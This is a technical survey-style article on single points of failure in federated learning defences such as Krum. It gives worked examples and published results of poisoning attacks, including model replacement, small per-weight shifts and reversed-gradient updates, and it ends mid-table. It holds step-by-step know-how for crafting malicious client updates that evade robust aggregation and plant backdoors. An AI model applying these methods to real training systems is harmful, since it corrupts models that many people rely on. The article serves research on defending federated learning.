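# Single points of failure in federated learning defences that trust one update or one reference

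## How federated learning works and how a defence can come to depend on one point

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the most useful data, such as photographs and typed messages, is what people least want to upload. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13.

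Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current model's weights. Each client then takes one or more steps of gradient descent, working out how the model's error on its own data changes with each weight and shifting the weights to reduce that error. It sends back an update, which is either the gradient or the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The update is a vector with one number per weight, 1,663,370 of them for a small image classifier in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine the updates into one vector, changes the shared model accordingly and starts the next round. In the original algorithm, Federated Averaging, the rule is a mean that weights each client by its number of training examples.

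The number of clients in federated learning varies widely. In the setting Avent and colleagues call cross-device, the server draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more, and a given phone will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, and most of them take part in every round. An attacker who controls one phone may therefore get only one chance to do harm, while one who controls a hospital's server gets a chance every round.

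Clients also hold different data. If the training examples were distributed among clients at random, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and each client's update would on average point in the same direction as an update computed on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues assumed from the start that the data would be non-IID, since a phone holds one person's photographs and typing. They wrote that a client's own error function can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall one. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes some resulting loss of performance as inevitable. Non-IID data also makes security harder. The server receives update vectors without the data behind them, so an update that points away from the rest may come from an attacker or from someone who writes in a different dialect.

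### Malicious clients

A malicious client, called a Byzantine client in the older vocabulary of distributed computing, may send any vector and may collude with others. By convention, n is the number of clients in a round and f is the number of malicious clients the aggregation rule should tolerate. The theory does not require bad intent. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of Byzantine failure, along with deliberate attack.

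Attackers have two main goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer when some trigger is present and leaves it working normally otherwise. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. A backdoor is harder to notice because overall accuracy hardly changes. An attacker can pursue either goal by tampering with a client's training data or by writing the update directly. Writing the update directly is at least as powerful, since poisoned data can reach the server only as an update.

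How much the attacker knows also matters. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, classify attackers by whether they see the honest clients' updates and whether they know the server's aggregation rule. An attacker with both is the strongest case. They concede that it has limited practical significance, but it shows how much damage an attack could do. Blanchard and colleagues assume this attacker. *PoCQ* (2026), which describes a defence for decentralised training, likewise lets its test attackers see the whole round as a "deliberate concession", although the protocol would hide most of it from them. But attackers can succeed with less knowledge. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attackers could not see the honest updates. They still cut accuracy by 45.6% when they knew the rule and by 44.5% when they did not,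 so keeping the rule secret gave the server almost no protection.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence in use. *FedStrategist* (2025) lists predictability among the well-documented weaknesses of fixed aggregation rules. Predictability is a weakness because it makes adaptive attacks possible. Some researchers use "adaptive" more loosely. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the adaptive attacker knows neither the rule nor the honest updates, and adjusts its behaviour based on the broadcast model, which every client receives.

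### Why one client can control an average

The case against plain averaging takes a few lines. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, consider any rule that outputs a weighted sum of the updates,

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where V₁ to Vₙ are the updates and none of the weights λ is zero. The plain average is the case where every λ equals 1/n. Suppose client n is malicious and wants the output to be some vector U. It sends

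Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The malicious term cancels all the honest ones and leaves U. This works for any number of honest clients and any choice of U. The server could prevent it by setting λₙ to zero, but it would have to know which client is malicious.

In an example with five clients and a model with two weights, four honest clients send the updates (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.0), (0.8, 0.4) and (1.0, 0.2), which add up to (4.0, 0.8) and average (1.0, 0.2). The fifth client is an attacker who wants the server to move the model by (−1, 3) instead. Five updates that average (−1, 3) must add up to (−5, 15), so the attacker sends (−9, 14.2), and the server computes an average of (−1, 3).

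This update is easy to spot, and it becomes easier to spot as the number of clients grows. With 1,000 clients and the same honest average, the attacker's first number would have to be −1,999. A server can weaken this crude version of the attack by capping the length of each update, which is called clipping, but this has no effect on an attacker who stays under the cap.

A more serious objection is that the attacker needs to know what everyone else is about to send. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, grant that this is usually unrealistic. But late in training, they point out, honest updates are small and change little from one round to the next, so an attacker can estimate the others' total by subtracting its own contribution from the last change in the model.

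*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) describes an attack that requires no guesswork. The attacker needs to know only the learning rate, the factor by which the server multiplies the summed gradients, and can estimate it after one round. It keeps a private copy of the model, trained only on its own data. When the server broadcasts the shared model, the difference between the two copies is exactly what the other clients contributed in the previous round. The attacker divides this difference by the learning rate, adds its own next gradient and sends the sum, which cancels the honest clients' contributions one round after they were made.

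Alipour and Amiri tried this with five clients, each holding two of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals. Ordinary training gave between 66% and 96% accuracy on each client's digits. When the third client attacked, the model scored 97.43% on that client's digits and 0.00% on everyone else's. The zeros confirm that the erasure was complete, but they make the result look slightly more extreme than it is, because a model trained only on fours and fives would never learn to answer "seven" anyway. The setting also favours the attacker, because every client takes part in every round and the server adds up whatever arrives.

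The corresponding backdoor attack is model replacement, from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model and scales it up enough to offset the averaging, so a single submission puts the backdoor into the shared model. The attack works best near the end of training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as less realistic in practical systems, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues think a distortion from one malicious update lasts at most a few rounds, and possibly only one. To keep control of the model, an attacker would therefore have to come back every round, as a cross-silo client can.

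### Where the dependence comes from

To defend against harmful updates, a server has to stop treating all updates alike. It can select some, compare them with a reference, or filter out the suspicious ones. This makes privacy harder to protect, because the cryptographic protocols known as secure aggregation hide individual updates from the server. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that operations such as medians are often inefficient to combine with these protocols.

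Some defences do not depend on a single vector. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each model weight separately, and in the five-client example it returns (1.0, 0.2), exactly the average of the honest updates. In many of the best-known defences, though, one update or one reference determines the result of the round.

The server may output one client's update, as in Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in place of the average. It may also compare every update with one reference point. As Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it, adaptive federated averaging (AFA) first computes a weighted average of the round's updates. It then computes the cosine similarity between each update and that average, which measures how closely their directions agree regardless of length. AFA discards the updates whose similarity falls outside a range computed from all the similarities.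 The server may also score every update along one direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes a fixed share of the updates, those with the largest projections on that direction. They reason that an update can do real damage only if it differs markedly from the honest ones along some direction.

The attraction is easy to see. Comparing clients in a million dimensions is awkward, and a distance, an angle or a projection turns each client into a single number that the server can rank. But the whole ranking is then only as good as the thing it refers to. Such a point can fail in three ways: the attacker captures it, the attacker knows it and stays close to it, or it is honest but unrepresentative. (This division is an ordering device adopted here, not an established taxonomy.)

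Capture means that the attacker either becomes the point the defence depends on or moves it. Blanchard and colleagues show how two colluding clients can do this to a rule that outputs the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Say three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for a model with a single weight. One attacker sends −43, which has no chance of being selected but pulls the average of all the updates down to −10, the value its partner sends. The partner's squared distances add up to about 1,452, against 2,057 for the honest client at 1.0, so the server picks −10. By sending a more extreme value, the first attacker can get its partner's update selected however far it is from the honest ones.

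An attacker who cannot move the reference point may still know or be able to guess where it is. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks start from an estimate of the honest average, choose a harmful direction and move the malicious update as far in that direction as the defence allows. One of them, Min-Max, keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the honest updates are from one another, so its distance from them looks normal. These attacks leave the reference point clean and do their damage within the deviation the defence allows around it. Non-IID data makes this worse, because the more the honest updates differ, the more deviation the server has to allow.

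The remaining failure can happen without an attacker. If five clients hold two digits each and the rule outputs one client's update, the model learns from only two digits in that round, even if that client is honest. If the server compares every client with a reference computed from unusual data, it will mistake ordinary clients for attackers and exclude them. The direction of greatest variation may also separate one group of honest users from another. Blanchard and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. Avent and colleagues caution that such guarantees depend on assumptions that often do not hold in federated learning.

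Fixing one of these failures can leave the others in place. If the server computes its reference from its own small, clean dataset, no client can take control of the reference, but the dataset may not resemble the clients' data.

### The server as a separate problem

In writing on distributed systems, "single point of failure" more often means the server, and Avent and colleagues use the phrase this way. An attacker who takes over the only server can "write whatever it wants to the final model", according to *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019). Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server but note in a footnote that state-machine replication, in which several machines run the same steps and agree on the result, could remove that single point of failure.

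Replicating the server protects against a server that departs from the aggregation rule, but not against a weakness in the rule itself. In the five-client example, ten copies of the server that all followed the rule would receive the same five updates and compute the same result, (−1, 3).

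## 2017: Krum replaces the average with one client's update

If any client can take over an average, the server could instead output a single update, the most typical of the round. The obvious rule is to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two colluding clients defeated this rule in the earlier example, and Blanchard and colleagues rejected it because it withstands only one malicious client.

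In an example with seven clients and a single-weight model, five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 29, and a second sends 5.667, the mean of all seven values. The second attacker's squared distances to the other six values add up to 653, while the lowest total for an honest client is 793, for the one that sent 1.2. The server selects the value with the smallest total, so it outputs 5.667, although no honest client sent more than 1.2.

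The attack works because, for any update U,

Σⱼ ‖U − Vⱼ‖² = n·‖U − V̄‖² + Σⱼ ‖Vⱼ − V̄‖²,

where V̄ is the plain average of all the updates. The last term is the same whichever update the server considers, so the rule always picks the update closest to the plain average. The attackers only have to move the average to where they want it and place one update there. To get 100 selected, the partner sends 100 and the first attacker sends 595. A lone attacker cannot do this. Without the partner there would be six clients, and the attacker's value would always lie five times as far from the average as the honest client at 1.0.

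### How Krum chooses

The value 29 distorts the average because it is included in the sum. To reduce the effect of such values, the server can examine every set of n − f updates and keep the set whose two most distant members are closest together. This rule gives distant updates much less influence, but with 57 clients and f = 27, the server must examine about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ sets. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculated in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that a single aggregation would take more than five months at a billion sets per second.

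Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, combines the two ideas. It scores each update by its squared distances to other updates, but counts only the n − f − 2 nearest:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ.

The server outputs the update with the lowest score, unchanged, and discards the rest. In the example, n = 7 and f = 2, so each update's score depends on its three nearest neighbours.

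| Value sent | Sender | Squared distances to all others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | honest | 819 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | honest | 812 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | honest | 806 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | honest | 799 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | honest | 793 | 0.14 |
| 5.667 | attacker | 653 | 62.6 |
| 29 | attacker | 4,465 | 2,096 |

Three honest clients, with updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, tie with a score of 0.06. Krum breaks ties in favour of the client with the smallest identifier, so it picks whichever of the three comes first in the server's list. The value 29 no longer affects any honest score, and the partner at 5.667 has no close neighbours.

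El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) explain in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* why Krum counts n − f − 2 updates. An honest client has at least n − f − 1 honest peers, which is four in the example. Krum counts one fewer, so it always leaves out at least one honest update, which is at least as far from the client's own update as every update Krum counts. The proof depends on this omitted honest update.

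### The guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues first define what a safe rule would have to achieve. Let g be the true gradient, and let every honest update be an independent draw from one distribution whose mean is g. The f malicious updates can be anything, including vectors that the attackers compute after seeing all the honest ones. A rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α from 0° up to but not including 90°, if it meets two conditions:

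1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is no larger than a linear combination of products of the honest updates' own moments, with exponents that add up to r.

Here E is the average over the honest clients' random draws of data, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90° apart. The first condition means that the server's step goes, on average, in a direction that reduces the model's error. The second prevents occasional outputs so large that they disrupt training. E does not average over the attackers' behaviour, for which the definition assumes the worst case.

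Krum meets this definition if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖,

and the angle is then given by sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖. Blanchard and colleagues argue that this made Krum the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed gradient descent.

The requirement on numbers is mild. Seven clients can include two attackers, and 100 clients can include 48. The requirement on noise is much harder to meet. In it, d is the number of weights in the model and σ measures how much an honest update typically errs on each weight, so √d·σ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The factor η comes out of the proof:

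η(n, f) = √( 2·( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

For seven clients and f = 2, the typical error in an honest update must be less than about 1/7 of the gradient's length. For 100 clients, the limit is about 1/21 when f = 10 and 1/59 when f = 30. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) treats this as a "VN condition", a limit on the ratio of the updates' variance to their norm.

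Even the tidy example does not meet this condition. If the true gradient is 1.0 and the five honest values show the typical error, σ is about 0.14, and 7.3σ is slightly more than 1. Krum still picks a sensible value there, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. When the condition is not met, the proof no longer applies, but an attack will not necessarily succeed.

### Why the number of weights matters

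Suppose an honest update is typically off by 0.01 on each weight. In a model with one weight, it lies about 0.01 from the true gradient. In the image classifier with 1,663,370 weights from McMahan and colleagues' experiments, it would lie about 12.9 away, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is about 1,290. Whether this breaks Krum's condition depends on the length of the gradient, which also grows if each additional weight has a substantial gradient of its own. If only a few weights do, the gradient grows little, but the noise on all the others still adds to the distance.

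Large d causes a second problem, even if the condition holds. A distance adds up the disagreements on all weights, so it doesn't show where they occur. Honest updates usually disagree a little on every weight. A malicious update could match the true gradient on all weights but one and put the whole 12.9 on that one, an error about 1,290 times the usual size. It would still be no farther from the true gradient, by Euclidean distance, than an honest update. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that training could then converge, as the theory predicts, to a useless model. They used this to build one of the first attacks on Krum.

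Larger batches make the noise condition easier to meet, since averaging each client's gradient over 100 examples cuts σ to a tenth of its single-example value. But the batches may have to be very large. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* compares the noise measured over the first 100 steps of training with the limit for Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates. With 18 clients and f = 5, the noise had to stay below about 0.08 of the gradient's length, which agrees with the formula for η. No batch size up to 256 met the limit for Multi-Krum, even with f = 1. The measurements cover one small academic model and dataset, so they are weak evidence about other tasks, but they suggest that practitioners often run such rules outside the conditions of the proof. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic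 Gradient Descent*, call this need for low noise the main weakness researchers had found in the defences of the time.

### How the proof handles a malicious winner

Krum can choose a malicious client's update. If both attackers in the example send 1.15, each is at distance zero from the other and has honest neighbours at 1.1 and 1.2, so each scores 0.005. The best honest score is 0.015, so Krum outputs 1.15. This does little harm, because an honest client might have sent the same value. The proof shows that a malicious update must be reasonably close to the honest ones for Krum to choose it.

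The argument is fairly easy when the winner is honest, since its update comes from the right distribution, but harder when the winner is malicious. A malicious winner must have a score no higher than any honest client's. At most f of the n − f − 2 neighbours counted in its score are malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The condition 2f + 2 < n guarantees at least one honest neighbour. The winner therefore cannot be far from the honest updates without getting a high score.

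That would be no help if attackers could also raise the honest clients' scores, as they did under the rejected rule. Here the spare honest update matters. A malicious update enters an honest client's score only if it is among the n − f − 2 nearest, and some honest update outside the count is then at least as far away. Blanchard and colleagues can therefore replace every distance to a malicious neighbour with a distance between two honest updates. The average squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², twice the average squared error of one. Adding up the terms gives

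‖E Kr − g‖² ≤ η(n, f)²·d·σ²,

where Kr is Krum's output. They compare the argument to the median of a list of numbers, which always lies between two honest values as long as more than half the numbers are honest.

The same reasoning is simpler in the seven-client example. Whatever the attackers send, the client at 1.0 scores at most 0.06, because it can count the honest values 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 as neighbours. A malicious update must therefore score 0.06 or less to be selected. It has only one malicious partner, so at least two of its three counted neighbours are honest, and it can score that low only if it lies between about 0.68 and 1.32. Under the rejected rule, the same two attackers could get any value selected.

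In higher dimensions, the inequality places Krum's average output inside a ball around g with radius η·√d·σ. If the radius is smaller than the length of g, the ball does not reach the origin, and every vector in it points less than 90° away from g. If the radius is half the length of g, α is 30° and the average step moves at least half of g's length in the direction of g.

### What the guarantee leaves open

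The ball limits how far the attackers can push the average output, but they can push in the same direction every round. This matters most late in training. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise usually does not, so the condition η·√d·σ < ‖g‖ eventually fails. *Fall of Empires* (2019) objects that this condition becomes less likely to hold as training converges.

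Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero, given a suitably decreasing learning rate and a condition on the shape of the error function far from the origin. Because the proof also assumes that the noise condition holds at every point, they interpret the result more modestly, as showing that training almost surely reaches a region where the error surface is "almost flat" and attackers can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. They leave open whether η could be smaller and whether 2f + 2 < n is the best possible limit.

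Krum's assumption that updates are identically distributed is probably its most serious weakness in federated learning. When clients hold different data, there may be no honest update near the overall gradient, and Krum will favour clients whose updates resemble one another. It may never select an update from a client with rare data, and it gives unselected updates no weight.

The server also has to choose f, and one NeurIPS reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues' paper asked how it could know the number of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that a rule designed for too few attackers can have an arbitrarily large error, with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean as their typical example. Setting f too high also weakens the guarantee. For Krum, they prove an upper bound of 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂) on the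 robustness coefficient, which is a rule's worst-case squared error divided by the spread of the honest updates. Here f is the true number of attackers and f̂ is the server's setting. With 20 clients and two attackers, the bound is 6.75 if the server guesses correctly and 10.8 if it assumes eight. For a correct guess, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, have since lowered the constant from 6 to about 5.8. These bounds do not require identically distributed updates, although the error they allow grows with the spread.

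Krum also assumes that some clients send entirely good vectors. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers faults that corrupt individual numbers in different clients' updates. Suppose seven clients train a model with seven weights, and each client's update has one corrupted number, in a different position for each client. Six of the seven values for every weight are good, so the coordinate-wise median works well, but any rule that outputs one client's whole vector must output a corrupted number. This model fits errors in storage or transmission better than it fits malicious clients, who control their whole update.

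### The price of using one update

Even without attackers, the selected update may not represent the group well. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) call Krum a medoid rule because it must choose one of the vectors it receives. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, can lie between them. They prove that Krum's approximation of the geometric median is unbounded even when every vector is honest, but the error itself need not be large. They divide it by the uncertainty that malicious vectors could cause, which is zero in this case, so even a tiny error counts as infinite.

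The loss of averaging has a larger practical effect. The mean of 100 independent honest updates has a hundredth of the variance of a single update, and Krum loses this reduction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, with no attackers present, Krum could need up to n times as many steps as averaging. In the original paper, Blanchard and colleagues presented the single-update version "for simplicity of presentation" and suggested averaging m selected updates to avoid wasting the other clients' work.

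Another NeurIPS reviewer voted against the paper largely for this reason. Krum lagged far behind averaging in the experiments without attackers, and the reviewer saw a benefit only once a third of the clients were malicious. The reviewer argued that averaging would remain very competitive at realistic failure rates. That is fair for accidental faults, but one deliberate attacker can control an average. The experiments may also have made Krum look slower than necessary. According to a third reviewer, the honest clients used batches of only three examples, which made each update noisy and gave averaging an unusually large advantage.

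Krum's running time was one of its selling points. The server compares every pair of updates on every weight, which takes time of order n²·d for n clients and d weights, while averaging takes only n·d. Blanchard and colleagues first gave Krum's time as n²·(d + log n), with the logarithm for sorting each client's distances. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues shortened this to n²·d in *Brief Announcement* and contrasted it with earlier methods of reaching approximate agreement on vectors, which take time of order nᵈ and are infeasible for a model with even a few dozen weights. With 100 clients and the 1,663,370-weight classifier, Krum needs about 8 billion squared differences per round, which is manageable for a server. With 5,000 clients, the upper end of Avent and colleagues' range for phones, it needs about 21 trillion.

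## From 2018: attacks that get a malicious update selected

Krum outputs one update and discards the rest. An attacker who can make a single malicious update look typical enough to be selected therefore determines the server's whole step for that round.

In the seven-client example, two colluding attackers both send 1.15. Krum selects this value because its score is 0.005, lower than the best honest client's 0.015. Krum's output is then 0.15 above the honest average of 1.0. A plain average of the same seven values would be about 1.04, so the attackers move Krum's output three and a half times as far as they would have moved the average.

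The malicious updates are selected because they are each other's nearest neighbours. Two attackers can get a low score by sending the same vector, even though a low score is supposed to show that several clients independently arrived at similar updates. More attackers make this easier. With 48 attackers among 100 clients, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 50 nearest neighbours. If all the attackers send the same vector, 47 of each malicious update's neighbours are copies at distance zero, and only three honest updates add to its score.

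With a single weight, the damage is still small. If the two attackers send 1.3, they score 0.05 each, but the honest client at 1.2 now has both of them nearby and scores 0.03, so Krum outputs 1.2. The attackers have pushed the output to the highest honest value without being selected, but they can't push it any higher.

### Why small shifts add up in a large model

Real models have far more than one weight, which changes what an attacker can hide. In the image classifier with 1,663,370 weights, an honest update that is typically off by 0.01 on each weight lies about 12.9 from the true gradient. Two honest updates lie about 18.2 from each other, because their independent errors both contribute to the distance.

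Now suppose an attacker knows the honest average and shifts every weight by 0.005, half the typical error. Nobody would notice the shift on any one weight, but over all the weights the shifts add up to a vector of length 6.4. The malicious update is still only about 14.4 from a typical honest update, which is closer than the honest updates are to one another. Krum will therefore tend to select it, even if the attacker acts alone.

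With d weights and a typical error of σ on each, the average squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ². If the attacker starts from the true gradient and shifts each weight by z typical errors, its average squared distance from an honest update is

(1 + z²)·d·σ².

This is smaller than 2dσ² whenever z is below 1. An honest update carries its own random error, which counts against it in every comparison, while the attacker can replace that error with a deliberate shift. Honest errors also tend to cancel over time because their direction changes each round, whereas the attacker can choose the same harmful direction every time.

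### 2018: a large change to one weight

El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack on Krum relies on the fact that Euclidean distance does not show which coordinates differ between two vectors. The attackers average the honest updates, add a large number γ to a single weight, and all send the result.

How large can γ be? Suppose the attackers are as numerous as Krum allows, so that n = 2f + 3. Krum then counts f + 1 neighbours for each update. For a malicious update, f − 1 of these are identical copies and two are honest, which gives a score of about 2(dσ² + γ²). An honest update has f + 1 honest neighbours at an average squared distance of 2dσ², so it scores about 2(f + 1)dσ². The malicious update wins as long as

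γ < √f·√d·σ.

This calculation is rough because it replaces each distance with its average, but it agrees with the pattern El Mhamdi and colleagues derived. The attackers' leeway grows with the size of the model, and against Krum it also grows with the number of attackers, because identical vectors lower one another's scores. In their MNIST experiment, with 27 attackers and about 80,000 weights, the attackers could introduce an error about 1,470 times the typical one, according to the formula.

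That experiment had 30 honest clients. The attack ran for only the first 50 rounds, but the model had not recovered 950 rounds later because the early steps had pushed the weights into a region that ordinary training did not escape. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest clients and 18 attackers, the attack ran in every round, and Krum's accuracy was down by 33% at round 1,000.

These are extreme proportions of attackers, so a further test with 30 honest clients and nine attackers is more informative. On MNIST with a high learning rate, Krum still produced an ineffective model. With a learning rate one fifth as large, it withstood the attack but learned more slowly than necessary, because a smaller learning rate limits both the harm from a bad step and the benefit from a good one.

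The attackers in these experiments could read every honest update. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this access may be unnecessary, because an attacker with representative data can estimate the gradient itself and add γ to the estimate. Their fix, Bulyan, compares the selected updates weight by weight.

### One malicious client among ten

A lone attacker has no copies of its update to lower its score. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave such an attacker the narrower aim of making the model label one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker and otherwise work normally. They divided Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and shoes, at random among ten clients. Random division makes the attack harder because honest updates then resemble one another and an unusual one stands out. The attacker could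 not see the other clients' updates for the current round.

To offset plain averaging over ten clients, an attacker has to multiply the malicious part of its update by about ten. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a factor of two was enough against Krum, which does not average. The smaller factor also keeps the malicious update closer to the others, which helps it get selected.

The attacker alternated between training the model to mislabel the sandal and training to keep the update inconspicuous. The second kind of training used ordinary data and penalised distance from the other clients' average update in the previous round, which the attacker could work out from the change in the shared model. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with an expected four if it had picked clients at random.

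The model learned the wrong label but still performed well on other pictures, so a server that checked only overall accuracy would not have detected the attack. The coordinate-wise median also failed to stop a lone attacker. Without multiplying its update, the attacker made the model assign the wrong label with nearly 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds. A rule can therefore let such an attack through even if it does not select one update as its output.

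### 2019: a small change to every weight

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack that makes a small change to every weight, moving it away from the average by a fixed number z of standard deviations. Earlier defences had assumed that an attacker must make a large change to do real harm. The attack did not need the honest clients' data, because the corrupted clients held a representative sample and could estimate the averages and standard deviations from their own updates.

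An attack on Krum needs only one client to send the crafted vector, because Krum uses only one update. The other corrupted clients mainly help with the estimates. A trimmed mean drops the extreme values for each weight and averages the rest, so attackers need enough malicious values to influence that average.

On CIFAR-10, with about 20% of 51 clients corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by the following proportions:

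| Aggregation rule | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The order is almost the reverse of what a defender would hope for. Baruch and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation, but Krum's output moves by a full standard deviation whenever it selects a malicious update.

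Another measurement by Baruch and colleagues supports this explanation. The clean model reached 59.6% accuracy, so the 66% fall under Krum leaves about 20%. When every client applied the same shift under plain averaging, accuracy was 20.9%. Corrupting a fifth of the clients therefore did about as much damage under Krum as corrupting all of them did under plain averaging. Even with 5% of clients corrupted, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

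The method can also plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10, with 12 of the 51 clients corrupted, the trigger worked on 95.1% of images under Krum and on 7.3% under averaging. Accuracy on normal images was 52.5% under Krum, low enough to look suspicious to an operator who knew what to expect, but perhaps not to one training a model on a new task.

Averaging isn't safe either. With stronger settings on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time under averaging, and a single client can control the average with a cruder attack. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule could use one client to attack an average and the rest to attack a robust rule.

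### A small step in the wrong direction

The other well-known attack of 2019 targets the direction of the server's step. Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta observed in *Fall of Empires* that many defences guarantee only a limited distance between their output and the true gradient, but training needs the inner product of the two to be non-negative. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse on average, even when the distance is small.

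Each of their attackers reverses and shrinks the average of the honest updates, sending −ε times that average for some small ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* writes this attack and the one by Baruch and colleagues in a common form, in which the attackers send an estimate of the true gradient plus a multiple of a fixed vector. That vector is built from the standard deviations in Baruch and colleagues' attack and from the reversed gradient in this one.

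A reversed gradient can pass as typical when the honest updates are noisy. Suppose the honest updates lie 12.9 from a true gradient of length 5, and ε is 0.1. The malicious update is then 5.5 from the true gradient and about 14.0 from a typical honest update, while the honest updates are 18.2 from one another. Shrinking the reversed gradient keeps the malicious update close to zero, which is not far from any of the honest updates when the true gradient is short. The same attackers would use a large reversed gradient against the coordinate-wise median, where the size of an extreme value makes no difference.

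*Fall of Empires* also contains a proof that Krum fails. It takes the largest number of attackers Krum allows and assumes that no honest update is farther from the honest average than that average is long. It also requires any two honest updates to differ by at least ε times that length. Krum then outputs the reversed vector if the number of honest clients exceeds

2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

For ε = 1, this means more than 20 honest clients, and for ε = 0.1, more than 884. This is again because all but two of the neighbours counted in a malicious update's score are copies of it. An honest update has no copies, so its score grows with the number of clients.

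In practice, the attack needs far fewer clients. Xie and colleagues broke Krum on CIFAR-10 with 14 honest clients and 11 attackers, who began attacking partway through training.

The result is consistent with Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, as Xie and colleagues note. Krum's proof rules out a reversed step on average as long as its noise condition holds. With 25 clients and f = 11, the condition requires the typical error in an honest update to be less than about 1/59 of the gradient's length. The attack works in the wide range of ordinary training where the error is larger.

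### Attacks built for the rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tailors the attack to the server's aggregation rule, whereas the attacks described so far use a general weakness of distances. The attacker works out which way the server's step would go without an attack, then searches for malicious updates that move the step as far as possible in the opposite direction under that rule. Each rule gives a different optimisation problem, so Fang and colleagues derived one attack for Krum and another for the trimmed mean and the median.

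In *FLTrust* (2020), a paper on a defence that gives the server its own data, Cao, Fang and colleagues later measured how Krum performs under both attacks. Most of their tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model got wrong.

| Dataset | Krum, no attack | Krum, attack built for Krum | Krum, attack built for trimmed mean | Plain average, attack built for Krum |
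|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
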